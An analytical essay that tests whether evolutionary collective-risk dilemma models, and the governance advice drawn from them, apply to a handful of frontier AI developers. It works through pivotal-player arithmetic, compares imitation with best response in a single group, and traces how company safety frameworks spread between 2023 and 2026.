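# Whether evolutionary collective-risk results transfer to governing a few AI developers

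## The collective-risk dilemma and its evolutionary model

A collective-risk dilemma is a game in which a group that contributes too little to a common target loses its remaining wealth with some probability. Every member wants to avert the disaster but would rather others contributed. The evolutionary biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested the game in the laboratory in 2008 as a small-scale version of the climate problem. Theorists then built evolutionary models of it, in which a strategy spreads because players copy whoever earns more. Based on these models, they advised institutions to agree in small groups, make the danger visible, keep demands modest, sanction locally, and let parties commit voluntarily.

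Most of these theorists had treaties and climate summits in mind. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) applies much of their advice to artificial intelligence. There the contribution might be money and staff for safety work, or it might be pacing, deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Whether this advice can guide the governance of a handful of AI companies depends on which features of the model produce each piece of advice. Those features are easiest to see in the arithmetic.

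### The laboratory game

Milinski and colleagues put volunteers into groups of six and gave each player €40 in a private account. In each of ten rounds, a player moved €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group reached its target of €120 by the end, everyone took home what remained in their private accounts. If it fell short, there was a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the version of the game, that all six lost what they had kept. Money in the common account was not returned to the players. In successful groups, it paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

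If all six players give €2 in every round, each gives €20 in total, the group hits the target exactly, and each player leaves with €20. If nobody gives anything, each player can expect to leave with €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. Compared with everyone giving €2 a round, the expected payoff from nobody giving is therefore better at 10% risk, equal at 50% and much worse at 90%.

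Ten groups played at each level of risk. None of them reached the target at 10%, one did at 50%, and five did at 90%. Players responded to the risk, but half the groups at 90% still failed, even though reaching the target would have left everyone five times better off. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a 2018 experiment that reran the 90% version as its baseline, treats that shortfall as the main result of the original.

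A contributor gives up some of their own resources to help avert the disaster, and a free-rider does not. The threshold is the number of contributors, or the total contribution, needed to avert the disaster. A player is pivotal when their contribution decides whether the group meets the threshold. Almost all of the theory's results depend on how often players are pivotal.

### A population of imitators

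Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, kept the threshold and the risk from the laboratory game but dropped most of its other features. Their players choose once, contributing either a fixed amount or nothing, so they can't wait to see whether others are contributing, as players could over the laboratory game's ten rounds.

Each of the N players in a group starts with an endowment b. A contributor gives up a share c of it, an amount cb. If at least M players contribute, the group is safe. If fewer do, disaster strikes with probability r. A free-rider earns b if the group meets the threshold and (1 − r)b on average if it does not. A contributor earns cb less than a free-rider in the same group.

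So within any single group, free-riders always earn more than contributors, and by the same amount. Contributors can still earn more on average because they face a different mix of groups. A group is the set of players who share one threshold and one loss, while the population is everyone who can copy everyone else. Santos and Pacheco assume a well-mixed population, in which any player is equally likely to meet or copy any other. They form groups from it at random and credit each strategy with its average earnings over all the groups that could form.

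Strategies then change by imitation. A player looks at another player picked at random and copies that player's strategy with a probability that rises with the other's advantage in earnings:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's earnings − own earnings)))

β sets how strongly earnings influence copying. At β = 0, earnings have no effect and a player copies the other's strategy half the time. Santos and Pacheco mostly use β = 5. At that value, with b = 1 and contributors earning 0.21 more than free-riders on average, a free-rider who looks at a contributor switches about 74% of the time, and a contributor who looks at a free-rider about 26%. Players therefore sometimes copy the worse strategy, which matters in small populations.

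In a very large population the noise averages out, and the fraction of contributors, x, changes at the rate x(1 − x) times the amount by which contributors' average earnings exceed free-riders'. This is the replicator equation, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory. It remains to work out when contributors earn more than free-riders on average.

### When contributing spreads

With the choices of the other N − 1 group members held fixed, one player's choice affects whether the group reaches the threshold only when exactly M − 1 of the others contribute. In that case, a contributor ends with b − cb and a free-rider can expect (1 − r)b, so contributing gains rb − cb. If M or more of the others contribute, the group is safe whatever the player does, and if M − 2 or fewer contribute, the group misses the threshold either way. In both of these cases, contributing wastes cb.

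The cost appears in every case and the benefit rb in just one. Averaged over all possible groups, the advantage of contributing is

b × (r × P(x) − c)

where P(x) is the probability of being pivotal. Since the other members come at random from a population with a fraction x of contributors, P(x) is the chance that exactly M − 1 of N − 1 draws are contributors:

P(x) = [number of ways to choose M − 1 players from N − 1] × x^(M−1) × (1 − x)^(N−M)

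Contributing spreads when r × P(x) > c, where r is the risk, P(x) is the probability of being pivotal, and c is the share of the endowment that a contributor gives up. This condition does not depend on the size of the endowment.

P(x) is zero when nobody contributes and zero when everybody does (provided M is between 1 and N), and it has a single peak at x = (M − 1)/(N − 1). If r times the height of that peak is below c, the share of contributors falls at every x until everyone free-rides. If it is above c, the two strategies earn the same at two values of x. The lower value is a tipping point below which contributors die out. The upper value is stable because the share of contributors moves back toward it after a small change in either direction.

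### Six players, then twenty

Santos and Pacheco's example has six players (N = 6), a threshold of three contributors (M = 3) and a contribution cost of a tenth of the endowment (c = 0.1). There are ten ways to pick two contributors from the other five players, so P(x) = 10x²(1 − x)³. This peaks at about 0.35 when x = 0.4, so even in the most favourable population, a player's contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold only about one time in three. Dividing 0.1 by 0.35 gives roughly 0.29, the lowest risk at which contributing can raise a player's expected payoff.

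At r = 0.9, the tipping point is near 13% contributors and the stable mix is near 72%. A population that starts with 10% contributors loses them all, while one that starts with 20% rises to 72%. Below the tipping point, most groups have too few contributors for one more to bring them to the threshold of three. Above 72%, most groups already have three without another contributor. At the stable mix, about 95% of groups meet the threshold, even though more than a quarter of the population contributes nothing. At r = 0.5, the tipping point rises to about 20% and the stable mix falls to about 63%.

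The 13% tipping point depends on how the model treats contributors in failed groups. Santos and Pacheco write that members of a failed group lose their remaining endowments, which would leave a contributor with nothing, but their formula also subtracts the contribution, cb, from that zero. If the calculation follows the written description instead, the tipping point at r = 0.9 drops to about 4%, while the stable mix hardly changes. The example also requires a much smaller share of the endowment than the laboratory game, where a fair share was half. The general pattern of these results is therefore safer to rely on than the percentages.

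If the group grows to twenty and the threshold stays at half, then N = 20 and M = 10. The peak of P(x) falls to about 0.18, because there are many more ways for the number of contributors among the other nineteen players to differ from nine, the only number that makes a player pivotal. The risk must now exceed about 0.55 before contributing can give a higher payoff than not contributing. At r = 0.9, contributing spreads only if more than 36% of the population already contributes. The share of contributors then settles at 59%, where about 84% of groups succeed. With a hundred players and a threshold of fifty, the peak is about 0.08. That is less than c, so contributors would die out even if missing the threshold made disaster certain.

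The threshold need not grow in step with the group, and the effect of size depends on whether it does. These are the values that the formula gives with c = 0.1:

| Group size N | Threshold M | Highest chance of being pivotal | Risk needed | Tipping point at r = 0.9 | Stable mix at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 13% | 72% |
| 6 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 45% | 98% |
| 20 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 3% | 23% |
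| 20 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 36% | 59% |

If a group of twenty needs only three contributors, contributing starts very easily but levels off at 23% of players, because most players can count on three others to contribute. In both comparisons, small groups have a stable mix with more contributors, but they have a lower tipping point only where the threshold grows with group size.

The results above assume a very large population. Santos and Pacheco also computed the six-player game for a population of 50, in which players occasionally switch strategy at random. When the risk is high, contributors are in the majority most of the time, wherever the population started, because a lucky run of switches eventually carries it over the tipping point. They conclude that small populations and random errors help cooperation. This is true of long-run averages, but those averages assume that groups that fail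 and lose everything start the next round with their endowments restored. For a disaster that can happen only once, how long the population stays below the tipping point before first crossing it seems more important.

### The advice

The case for small groups is that each member is more likely to be pivotal in them. Santos and Pacheco therefore propose replacing world summits with local agreements within groups that are small relative to the whole population. In their review of this work, *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization*, Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014) add that group size matters relative to the population, and that the larger this ratio is, the higher the risk must be before cooperation takes hold. *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* provides some support from human subjects. Nine people played a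 version of the 2008 game at 90% risk, either as one group or as three subgroups of three, and the experimenters favored the subgroups.

Pacheco and colleagues rank visible risk as the most important factor. In the formula, a larger r lowers the tipping point and raises the share of contributors in the stable mix. A larger loss has the same effect as a more probable one. In *Solving the collective-risk social dilemma with risky assets*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2014) gave players additional assets that the disaster would also destroy. With five players, a threshold of three, a cost of a tenth of the endowment and a risk of only 0.2, contributors die out in the ordinary game; by the pivotal arithmetic, extra assets worth a little over a third of the endowment are enough for them to survive. These results don't directly support the advice to publicise the danger. In the formula, r changes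 what players earn, and players copy those who earn more, whereas a warning changes what players believe. LaCroix and Mohseni address this by defining r as perceived risk, which works only if players also judge one another's success by what they fear might happen and not by what has happened so far.

Modellers disagree about whether demands should be modest, partly because "demand" can refer to the cost or to the threshold. A lower cost helps in every version of the model. A lower threshold makes cooperation easier to start but leaves fewer contributors once it has started, as the two six-player rows of the table show. Santos and Pacheco therefore recommend stringent requirements inside small groups. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend starting with a few modest proposals, arguing that a population may almost never reach a demanding agreement even where it would be stable.

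*Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) complicates this further. Its model places players on a grid, in overlapping groups of five, and the risk falls gradually as a group nears its target instead of vanishing at a single point. With moderate targets, contributors did better the more sudden the drop in risk. When the target was so high that all five had to contribute, a nearly sudden drop eliminated contributors, while a more gradual one led everyone to contribute. This is probably because, under a sudden drop, a group that just misses its target faces the same risk as one that never tried, so its contributors gain no advantage that would lead neighbours to copy them. Overall, the evidence clearly favours low costs, but it favours low thresholds only as a way to get cooperation started.

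The recommendation to sanction locally goes back to *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013), which compared kinds of sanctioning institution. In their later review, they prefer institutions that each group funds for itself to a single global one.

The proposal for voluntary commitments comes from a different model. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race for supremacy in some domain of AI, in which developers choose whether to take risks to win. It proposes that developers choose freely whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely, and that peers or an institution then punish those who break it. Short descriptions of the proposal tend to omit the punishment. LaCroix and Mohseni also favour voluntary participation, but because it lets people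 inclined to cooperate find each other and succeed together. Their own model instead forms groups at random.

### Five assumptions behind it

Santos and Pacheco's model requires many groups, since with only one there is nothing to compare. Contributors can earn more on average only because some groups succeed while others fail, and because players in failed groups can see and copy players in successful ones.

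Their results also depend on imitation, which they chose deliberately. They write that rational players facing the game once would all free-ride, since free-riders always earn more than contributors in the same group, but that conclusion does not follow. Suppose that exactly three of six players contribute, at r = 0.9 and c = 0.1. A contributor who stops goes from 0.9b to an expected 0.1b, and a free-rider who starts pays 0.1b for nothing, so nobody gains by switching. All six are playing what economists call a best response, the action that pays a player most given what the others do. An imitator in the same group, however, would see that free-riders earn more and copy them. The two rules can give opposite predictions for the same six players, and a company with a strategy department may be closer to a best responder than to an imitator.

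The model's threshold is sharp and stays the same in every game. Pacheco and colleagues instead drew the required number of contributors at random from a range around four, in groups of eight. When the range was wide enough, the tipping point and the stable mix both disappeared, and free-riding gave a higher payoff whatever the others did. Nobody knows of a number of careful AI companies, or an amount of safety spending, at which the danger from AI drops to zero.

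The models also differ from AI development in the source of the risk. They use external risk, a probability of disaster that the modeller fixes and the players can change only by reaching the threshold. Chen and colleagues relax this on their grid, where each contribution lowers the risk a little, but free-riders still add nothing to it. AI companies face self-generated risk, a probability of disaster that the players' own development choices raise or lower. A company that declines to hold back is building the technology that might cause the disaster, and may be earning more by doing so.

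Finally, the players all have the same endowment, pay the same cost and stand to lose the same amount. Santos and Pacheco partly relaxed this assumption by placing 500 players on a network in which a few players belong to many groups and most belong to only a few groups. When risk was high, the stable share of contributors rose, because well-connected contributors do well and their neighbours copy them. The players still have equal wealth, however, and Pacheco and colleagues name wealth inequality as an important ingredient that their model leaves out.

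### The frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, and there are very few of them. In August 2026 *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a survey by the Chinese trade publication TMTPost, counted four American leaders: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and xAI, which has merged with the rocket company SpaceX. By late November the commentator Michael Parekh, in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026), saw a race between just two, Anthropic and OpenAI. He put their annualised revenue at $81 billion and about $70 billion respectively, and their commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and $750 billion. Anthropic had just listed its shares at a valuation of $1.3 trillion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*); OpenAI, still private, was worth about as much. American policy already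 treats these companies as a class. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

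## The model applied to AI, with many groups and with one

LaCroix and Mohseni wrote about codes of ethics for AI research, not about frontier developers. They cite a survey that counted 84 documents setting out ethical principles for such research, 88% of them released since 2016. Such documents seldom come with effective enforcement, so LaCroix and Mohseni asked when people would follow a code without it. They used Santos and Pacheco's game nearly unchanged, which makes their paper the most direct transfer of the collective-risk results to AI.

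### Researchers in laboratories

The players are individual AI researchers. A researcher contributes by following a proposed norm, such as taking extra precautions or turning down a lucrative project, and free-rides by ignoring it. A group is any unit that can sustain shared norms, such as a laboratory or a university department. The population has 100 members, and group sizes range from 1 to 20. The threshold is a share of the group, rounded up to a whole number of people.

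The one new parameter, m, is the fraction of the endowment that a disaster destroys. In the original game a disaster took everything. Here a free-rider whose group misses the threshold can expect to keep (1 − rm)b, so in a very large population contributing spreads when

r × m × P(x) > c

where P(x) is still the probability of being pivotal. Only the product of r and m matters. Players respond in the same way to a 90% chance of losing a tenth of what they have and to a 9% chance of losing all of it. And since m cannot exceed 1, the worst that can happen to a player is the loss of their own endowment. Harm to people outside the group has no effect on anyone's earnings, which is a large omission for a technology that could injure people who had no say in building it.

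Researchers copy each other by the same rule as before, and LaCroix and Mohseni give earnings the same influence as Santos and Pacheco did (a strength of 5). But random changes, which ignore earnings, make up one step in ten instead of one in a hundred.

The results fall into four kinds. In the first, free-riding is the only stable state. In the second and third, free-riding and a mix of the two strategies are both stable, but the population spends most of its time near free-riding in the second and near the mix in the third. In the fourth, which is rare, universal contribution is the only stable state.

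Groups of one show how the rare case can arise. A lone researcher who contributes meets the threshold and keeps (1 − c)b, while one who does not can expect (1 − rm)b, so contributing has the higher expected payoff whenever rm is greater than c. As groups grow, each member's contribution is less likely to decide whether the group meets the threshold, and free-riding becomes more common.

The range of conditions under which a group can sustain contributions depends heavily on the cost of contributing. In the charts where they vary the risk and the size of the loss, LaCroix and Mohseni set the cost at 1% of the endowment, a tenth of the figure in Santos and Pacheco's example. At that cost, a group of twenty that needs ten contributors can sustain some contribution once rm, the risk multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds about 0.06, compared with 0.55 at a cost of 10%.

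They also state that smaller groups favour contributing at every setting of the model. This is too strong, because the pattern can fail when the threshold is rounded up. With a threshold of one half, groups of five and groups of six both need three contributors. If 20% of the population contributes, a player is pivotal about 15% of the time in a group of five and 20% of the time in a group of six, so the larger group favours contributing more. The appendix's formulas for average earnings also omit a division by each strategy's share of the population. Read literally, they would make whichever strategy is more common look more profitable. The correct averages can produce the four outcomes in the paper, so the error may be only in the printed formulas.

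### Five morals and a caution

LaCroix and Mohseni draw five morals:

1. Lowering the cost of contributing makes success more likely.
2. Small, decentralised groups may help to sustain contributing.
3. Voluntary participation may help it spread.
4. It is important to assess the risks and consequences of failure accurately.
5. Combining many proposals may undermine all of them.

The lessons about cost and group size come from the simulations. The model does not test the lesson about voluntary participation, because its groups form at random. The fifth lesson combines the model's finding that demanding thresholds are hard to reach with the logical point that nobody is more likely to accept a whole package than its least attractive part.

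The fourth moral is broader than its wording suggests, because r and m stand for what players perceive. The authors therefore reason that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, since failing to contribute when it matters is worse than contributing unnecessarily. This is reasonable when contributing costs 1% of the endowment, but much less clearly so for a company that would have to give up months of development. A warning that proved wrong would also presumably make the next one less credible.

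The model leaves out some of what would matter most in practice. LaCroix and Mohseni assume that players keep their promises to contribute, and they include neither rewards for contributing nor punishment for free-riding. They also caution that it is "hardly obvious" that dilemmas such as climate change and nuclear proliferation are similar enough to AI for conclusions about them to apply wholesale. This caution applies to their own results too, since their equations are the climate model's with one more parameter. They describe those results as tentative hypotheses that need experiments and other evidence.

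The worked example is UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, which was then drafting a global recommendation on the ethics of AI. The players are its 193 member states and 11 associate members. A state contributes by ratifying the recommendation and free-rides by not ratifying it. The advice to UNESCO follows the lessons drawn from the model, and includes consulting both experts and the public.

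They acknowledge that the advice about small groups is hard to apply here, because UNESCO's membership is neither small nor decentralised. They suggest a framework whose details each state fills in, much as Canada divides powers between its federal and provincial governments, and expect this to create smaller cooperative subgroups. But separate national rules create separate groups in the model's sense only if one country can avert its own disaster while its neighbour suffers one. That might be possible with biased hiring software, but it is hard to see how it could be with an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

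### When the population is one group

LaCroix and Mohseni attribute the advantage of small groups to cooperation spreading as people observe other groups succeeding. Their setup always has other groups to observe, because 100 players in groups of at most 20 make at least five groups.

To see how much depends on this, take a population of Z players divided at random into groups of N, and pick one contributor and one free-rider. The chance that they are in the same group is (N − 1)/(Z − 1). If they are, they share the same success or failure, and the free-rider earns cb more. If they are in different groups, each of them is joined by members drawn from the same pool of other players. The contributor then has the usual advantage of possibly being pivotal, worth rb times the probability P of being pivotal, and pays the usual cost cb. Averaging the two cases gives

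contributors' advantage = b × [r × P × (Z − N)/(Z − 1) − c]

When the population is much larger than the group, the fraction (Z − N)/(Z − 1) is close to 1 and the original condition returns. When the whole population is one group, N equals Z and the fraction is zero. The advantage is then −cb, meaning that a free-rider always earns cb more than a contributor. Raising the risk to certainty does not help contributors, because the risk no longer appears in the formula.

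This result holds even without a sharp threshold. If the danger fell a little with each contribution, or rose with each free-rider, everyone in the single group would still face the same danger, and the difference in earnings would still be cb. The result does assume that players have equal endowments and stand to lose equally.

Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, had already found the same result in a related game. Each contributor pays a fixed cost into a common fund. The fund is multiplied by a factor F and shared equally among the group. In one version, it pays out only if the number of contributors reaches a threshold. When the group is the whole population, contributors always earn less than free-riders, with or without the threshold.

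Their numerical example has no threshold. Groups have ten members and the fund multiplies contributions by twelve, so each euro a player contributes returns €1.20 to that player, whatever anyone else does. Yet in any population smaller than 55, free-riders earn more than contributors, because they get the same return from each contribution in their group and pay nothing. Players who copy the higher earner will therefore tend to stop contributing, even though contributing makes them money.

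More generally, results from very large populations cannot be relied on in small ones. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative cannot displace it once everyone uses it. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) cites work showing that, in a small population, passing the standard test for stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strategy to be stable.

Santos and Pacheco tried groups of 4 to 48 players in a population of 50. For groups of 48, the fraction in the formula is 2/49, or about 0.04, so contributing loses whenever it costs more than about 4% of the endowment, even if missing the threshold makes disaster certain. Their equations assume that every local group has its own disaster, and their case for local agreements depends on this assumption. If the climate, or an AI system, can harm everyone at once, splitting the negotiators into smaller groups does not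 confine the harm to one group.

LaCroix and Mohseni's method could not have produced the one-group result, because it fills groups as if from an infinite population and so leaves out the fraction. The error is modest in their own setting. With 100 players in groups of twenty, a threshold of ten and a cost of 10%, the correct calculation raises the lowest workable value of rm from about 0.55 to about 0.62. For four companies facing one disaster, the correct calculation gives no contributors where theirs gives a stable mix.

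### Four companies, two ways of choosing

Suppose that four frontier developers form the whole population and the only group. Each starts with an endowment of 1 (b = 1), contributing costs a tenth of it (c = 0.1), at least three must contribute (M = 3), and missing that threshold brings a 90% chance of disaster (r = 0.9). Their expected earnings are:

| Companies contributing | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns |
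|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | – |

In every row that has both kinds of company, the free-riders are ahead by 0.1.

The four companies now imitate one another, starting with three contributors that earn 0.9 each and one free-rider that earns 1. With a copying strength of 5, a contributor that compares itself with the free-rider switches about 62% of the time, while the free-rider switches about 38% of the time when it compares itself with a contributor. Once one contributor has switched, the group is below its threshold and all four companies are much worse off. Copying still favours free-riding, because the two remaining contributors expect 0 and the two free-riders expect 0.1. The rule compares a company's payoff only with a rival's, not with what the company earned before, so it does not account for the loss caused by the switch.

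If each company now chooses its best response, again starting from three contributors, none gains by switching, as in the group of six. A contributor that stopped would see its payoff fall from 0.9 to 0.1, and the free-rider's payoff would fall from 1 to 0.9 if it started contributing. Three contributors is therefore an equilibrium, and it remains one at any risk above 0.1, the cost of contributing. Below that, a pivotal contributor would do better to stop and accept the risk.

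The two rules give different results because they use different comparisons. The imitator compares its own payoff of 0.9 with the free-rider's 1, while the best responder compares it with the 0.1 it would earn if it stopped contributing. In a single group, the free-rider earns 1 only because three other companies contribute. A contributor that copied it would leave only two, so the free-rider's payoff is a bad estimate of what the contributor would earn by switching. In a large population with many groups, the average free-rider faces the same mix of other players that a contributor would face after switching, so the estimate is good and the two comparisons agree.

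LaCroix and Mohseni write that their copying rule becomes best response when earnings have unlimited influence. This does not hold for four companies in one group, because a contributor that looked at the free-rider would then always copy it, which is the opposite of its best response.

Best response does not guarantee a good outcome, though. If nobody contributes, a company that starts alone loses 0.1 and averts nothing, so universal free-riding is also an equilibrium. With two contributors, a free-rider gains 0.8 by joining and a contributor gains 0.1 by stopping, so either could move next. If a free-rider moves first, the group reaches its threshold, but if a contributor does, the other contributor soon has reason to stop as well.

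The four companies must also settle which one doesn't contribute. Pacheco and colleagues mention a smaller version of this problem, "three in a boat, two must row". If two others are rowing, the third would rather rest, but if only one is rowing, the third should join in. With four companies, there are four equilibria with three contributors, one for each possible free-rider, and each company prefers the one in which it is the free-rider. Each might hold back in the hope that the other three will act. Under best response, the difficulty is agreeing on which three companies will contribute and getting them to start. Under imitation, the companies could still move away from this arrangement after agreeing on it and starting.

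### If companies care about their lead

A contributor has reason to copy the free-rider and stop contributing if it wants to be ahead of its rivals, though doing so looks foolish if it wants to earn as much as possible.

Suppose that each company values its own earnings minus w times the average earnings of the other three. At w = 0 it cares only about what it earns, and at w = 1 only about its lead over the others. When three companies contribute and one of them stops, its own earnings fall by 0.8 and the other three lose 0.9 each. It therefore keeps contributing if 0.8 is greater than 0.9w, which means that w must be below about 0.89. For any cost and risk, the condition is

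w < 1 − c/r

At w = 1, stopping always improves a company's position by exactly cb. Imitation in a single group therefore favours the same choice as best response among companies that care only about their lead.

At high risk, an arrangement among three companies can hold despite considerable rivalry. The companies could give their rivals' earnings almost nine-tenths of the weight they give their own and still keep to it. At a risk of 0.2, that limit falls to half. Each company acts on the risk it believes in, so one that is both highly competitive and sceptical of the danger would be the first to leave. The formula also assumes that the disaster would hurt rivals as much as the company that caused it.

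Biologists call this the spite effect, after work by W. D. Hamilton in 1970. In *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, Heydon (2023) describes how spiteful individuals in a finite population receive more than their share of the benefits of other people's helpfulness, because helpful individuals are more likely to meet spiteful ones than each other. For example, when three of the four companies contribute, the free-rider is grouped with three contributors, while each contributor is grouped with only two others.

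Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that a similar effect occurs in markets. When identical firms choose how much to produce and copy the most profitable among them, output rises to the competitive level, where they earn no more than if none of them could influence the price. Extra output lowers the price for everyone, but the firm that produces more still earns more than its rivals, so the others copy it. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extends this result to a wider class of games that includes the shared use of a common resource.

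AI companies are far from identical, and Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that even the slightest difference in costs upsets the market result. Every outcome in which the firms all act alike then occurs some of the time in the long run. But in their experiment, the competitive outcome still predicted people's behavior well, so a small cost difference between firms may matter less in practice than in the proof. Whether people imitate is less certain. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999) found the players in their market experiment "rather reluctant to imitate".

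### Adding regions or random experiments

If imitation fails because there is only one group, more groups ought to help, and the formula shows how many it takes. Keep groups of four with a threshold of three and a cost of 0.1, and suppose that chance decides which companies share a group:

| Number of groups | Companies in total | Lowest risk at which contributors can earn more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | none |
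| 2 | 8 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.24 |
| Very many | Very many | 0.23 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the second group. With eight companies and a risk of 0.9, contributors earn more than free-riders on average whenever three to six companies contribute.

Real companies do not change regions at random, but fixed regions can have a similar effect if companies look at rivals abroad as well as at home. If three of the four companies in one region contribute and none of the four in the other do, the contributors earn 0.9 each. The free-riders average 0.28, because the one in the safe region earns 1 and the four in the region at risk expect 0.1 each. Contributing looks like the better strategy, so companies in the second region have a reason to copy it.

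However, the effect weakens as regions succeed. Once both regions have three contributors, the six contributors earn 0.9 and the two free-riders earn 1, so imitation favours free-riding again. Contributors earn more than free-riders only while some region is failing visibly enough for others to learn from it. Learning this way may be tolerable when failure means a lawsuit or a product recall, but not when it means a disaster that a region might not recover from.

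The regions must also have separate losses. If a failure in either region would bring disaster to both, either all eight companies suffer the loss or none does, and free-riders are ahead by cb whatever the risk. Separate agreements among American and Chinese developers would therefore help imitators only against dangers that stay within one country.

Random experimentation increases contributions less among four companies than in Santos and Pacheco's population of 50, because the four have no tipping point to overcome. Contributors earn less than non-contributors however many there are. If a random company switches strategy regardless of earnings in 1% of steps, the rate Santos and Pacheco used, and all other changes come from copying at a strength of 5, then at least three companies contribute about 20% of the time. About 71% of the time, none do. These figures are the same whether the risk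 is 90% or zero.

At a switching rate of 10%, the companies meet the threshold about 25% of the time. If all four decided by tossing coins, they would meet it 31% of the time, so copying one another makes them do worse than chance. Even the 20% figure depends heavily on companies copying each other with little regard for earnings. If earnings had ten times as much influence and the rate of random switching stayed at 1%, the threshold of three contributors would be met less than 0.01% of the time.

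### What "small group" can mean for four companies

For best responders, small groups have an advantage that does not depend on copying. The formula for the probability of being pivotal still applies, with x now a company's estimate of how likely each of the others is to contribute, instead of the share of contributors in a population. With three other companies and a threshold of three, that probability is 3x²(1 − x). At a risk of 0.9 and a cost of 0.1, contributing is the company's best response if x is between about 22% and 96%. Below that range, it expects the group to fail even if it contributes, and above it, the other three seem likely to succeed without its help.

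A group of twenty that needs fifteen contributors requires the same proportion as a group of four that needs three, but each member has at most a 20% chance of being pivotal, compared with 44% in the group of four. For contributing to be worthwhile, the risk must exceed about 0.49 in the larger group and about 0.23 in the smaller one. A small group therefore makes contributing easier to justify, even when there is only one group and nobody outside it to copy.

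Four companies may also be able to observe each other well enough that they no longer need these estimates. A company knows that it is pivotal if it knows that exactly two others are contributing and that three contributors are needed. The example assumes that three is the right number. The advice to keep groups small therefore becomes advice to make each company's contribution visible and clearly necessary, which having few companies in the industry does not ensure by itself.

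Market experiments suggest that four firms may already be too many for restraint to develop by itself. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth had people play competing firms for 1,200 periods, long enough to learn that they would all earn more if they all produced less. Pairs gradually learned to do this, but no group of four restrained its output permanently. The average output of the groups of four stayed above the level at which no firm could earn more by changing its own output alone.

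Their task was harder than that of the four companies in the example, because a firm holding back in such a market can gain at once by producing more, whereas a pivotal contributor that stops immediately loses 0.8. Still, the contrast between two firms and four suggests that the two leading developers would find it easier to sustain an understanding than all four would. An understanding between two would be enough only if their restraint alone could avert the disaster, which it could not with a threshold of three.

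## How company safety frameworks spread

Imitation and best response give opposite predictions for the same four companies, so it matters which better describes how AI companies change their minds about safety. The best evidence comes from their safety frameworks, in which each developer describes which AI capabilities would be dangerous and which safeguards it will apply when its models reach them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and within about eighteen months eleven other developers had one.

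Publishing a framework takes few resources, so it doesn't amount to contributing in the collective-risk model. A company starts to contribute when one of its AI models reaches a dangerous level and the promised safeguards take up money, computing power or time. The spread of frameworks therefore shows how companies adopt a practice that demands little of them, and the clauses in the frameworks are better evidence of what companies would do once safety demanded much more.

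### From one framework to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's first version took effect on September 19 of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version dated December 18, 2023. The version history in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* begins on May 17, 2024.

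Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below limits it set itself. Four more companies joined later.

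| Period | Developers publishing a first framework | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Rest of 2024 | Naver, Magic | 5 |
| Early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) | 12 |

METR counted the same twelve companies at some point between May 2025 and February 2026, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework was in force. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, and the other eight signatories were not on METR's list.

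The leading companies have kept revising their safety frameworks. Anthropic's version 3.4, its ninth, took effect on July 8, 2026, and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from April 17, 2026. OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 version on September 1, 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached its highest danger level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way.

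### Copying, common demand or calculation

If companies copy success, we should expect them to adopt a practice after seeing it benefit another company, and to copy the most successful rival most readily. If they are responding to a common demand from governments or recruits, they should adopt the practice at about the same time, regardless of which company is ahead. If they are choosing strategically, their safeguards should depend on what their rivals do.

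OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains direct evidence of copying. In one footnote, OpenAI notes that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and in another it credits Meta with informing its criteria for which dangers to track. But Meta's framework was then about ten weeks old and had had little time to prove profitable. And when OpenAI published its first framework in 2023, it was well ahead of Anthropic commercially. In the evolutionary model, a player can copy a less successful one but is less likely to do so than to copy a more successful one. OpenAI seems to have borrowed good drafting, which a company might do whether or not the other was earning more.

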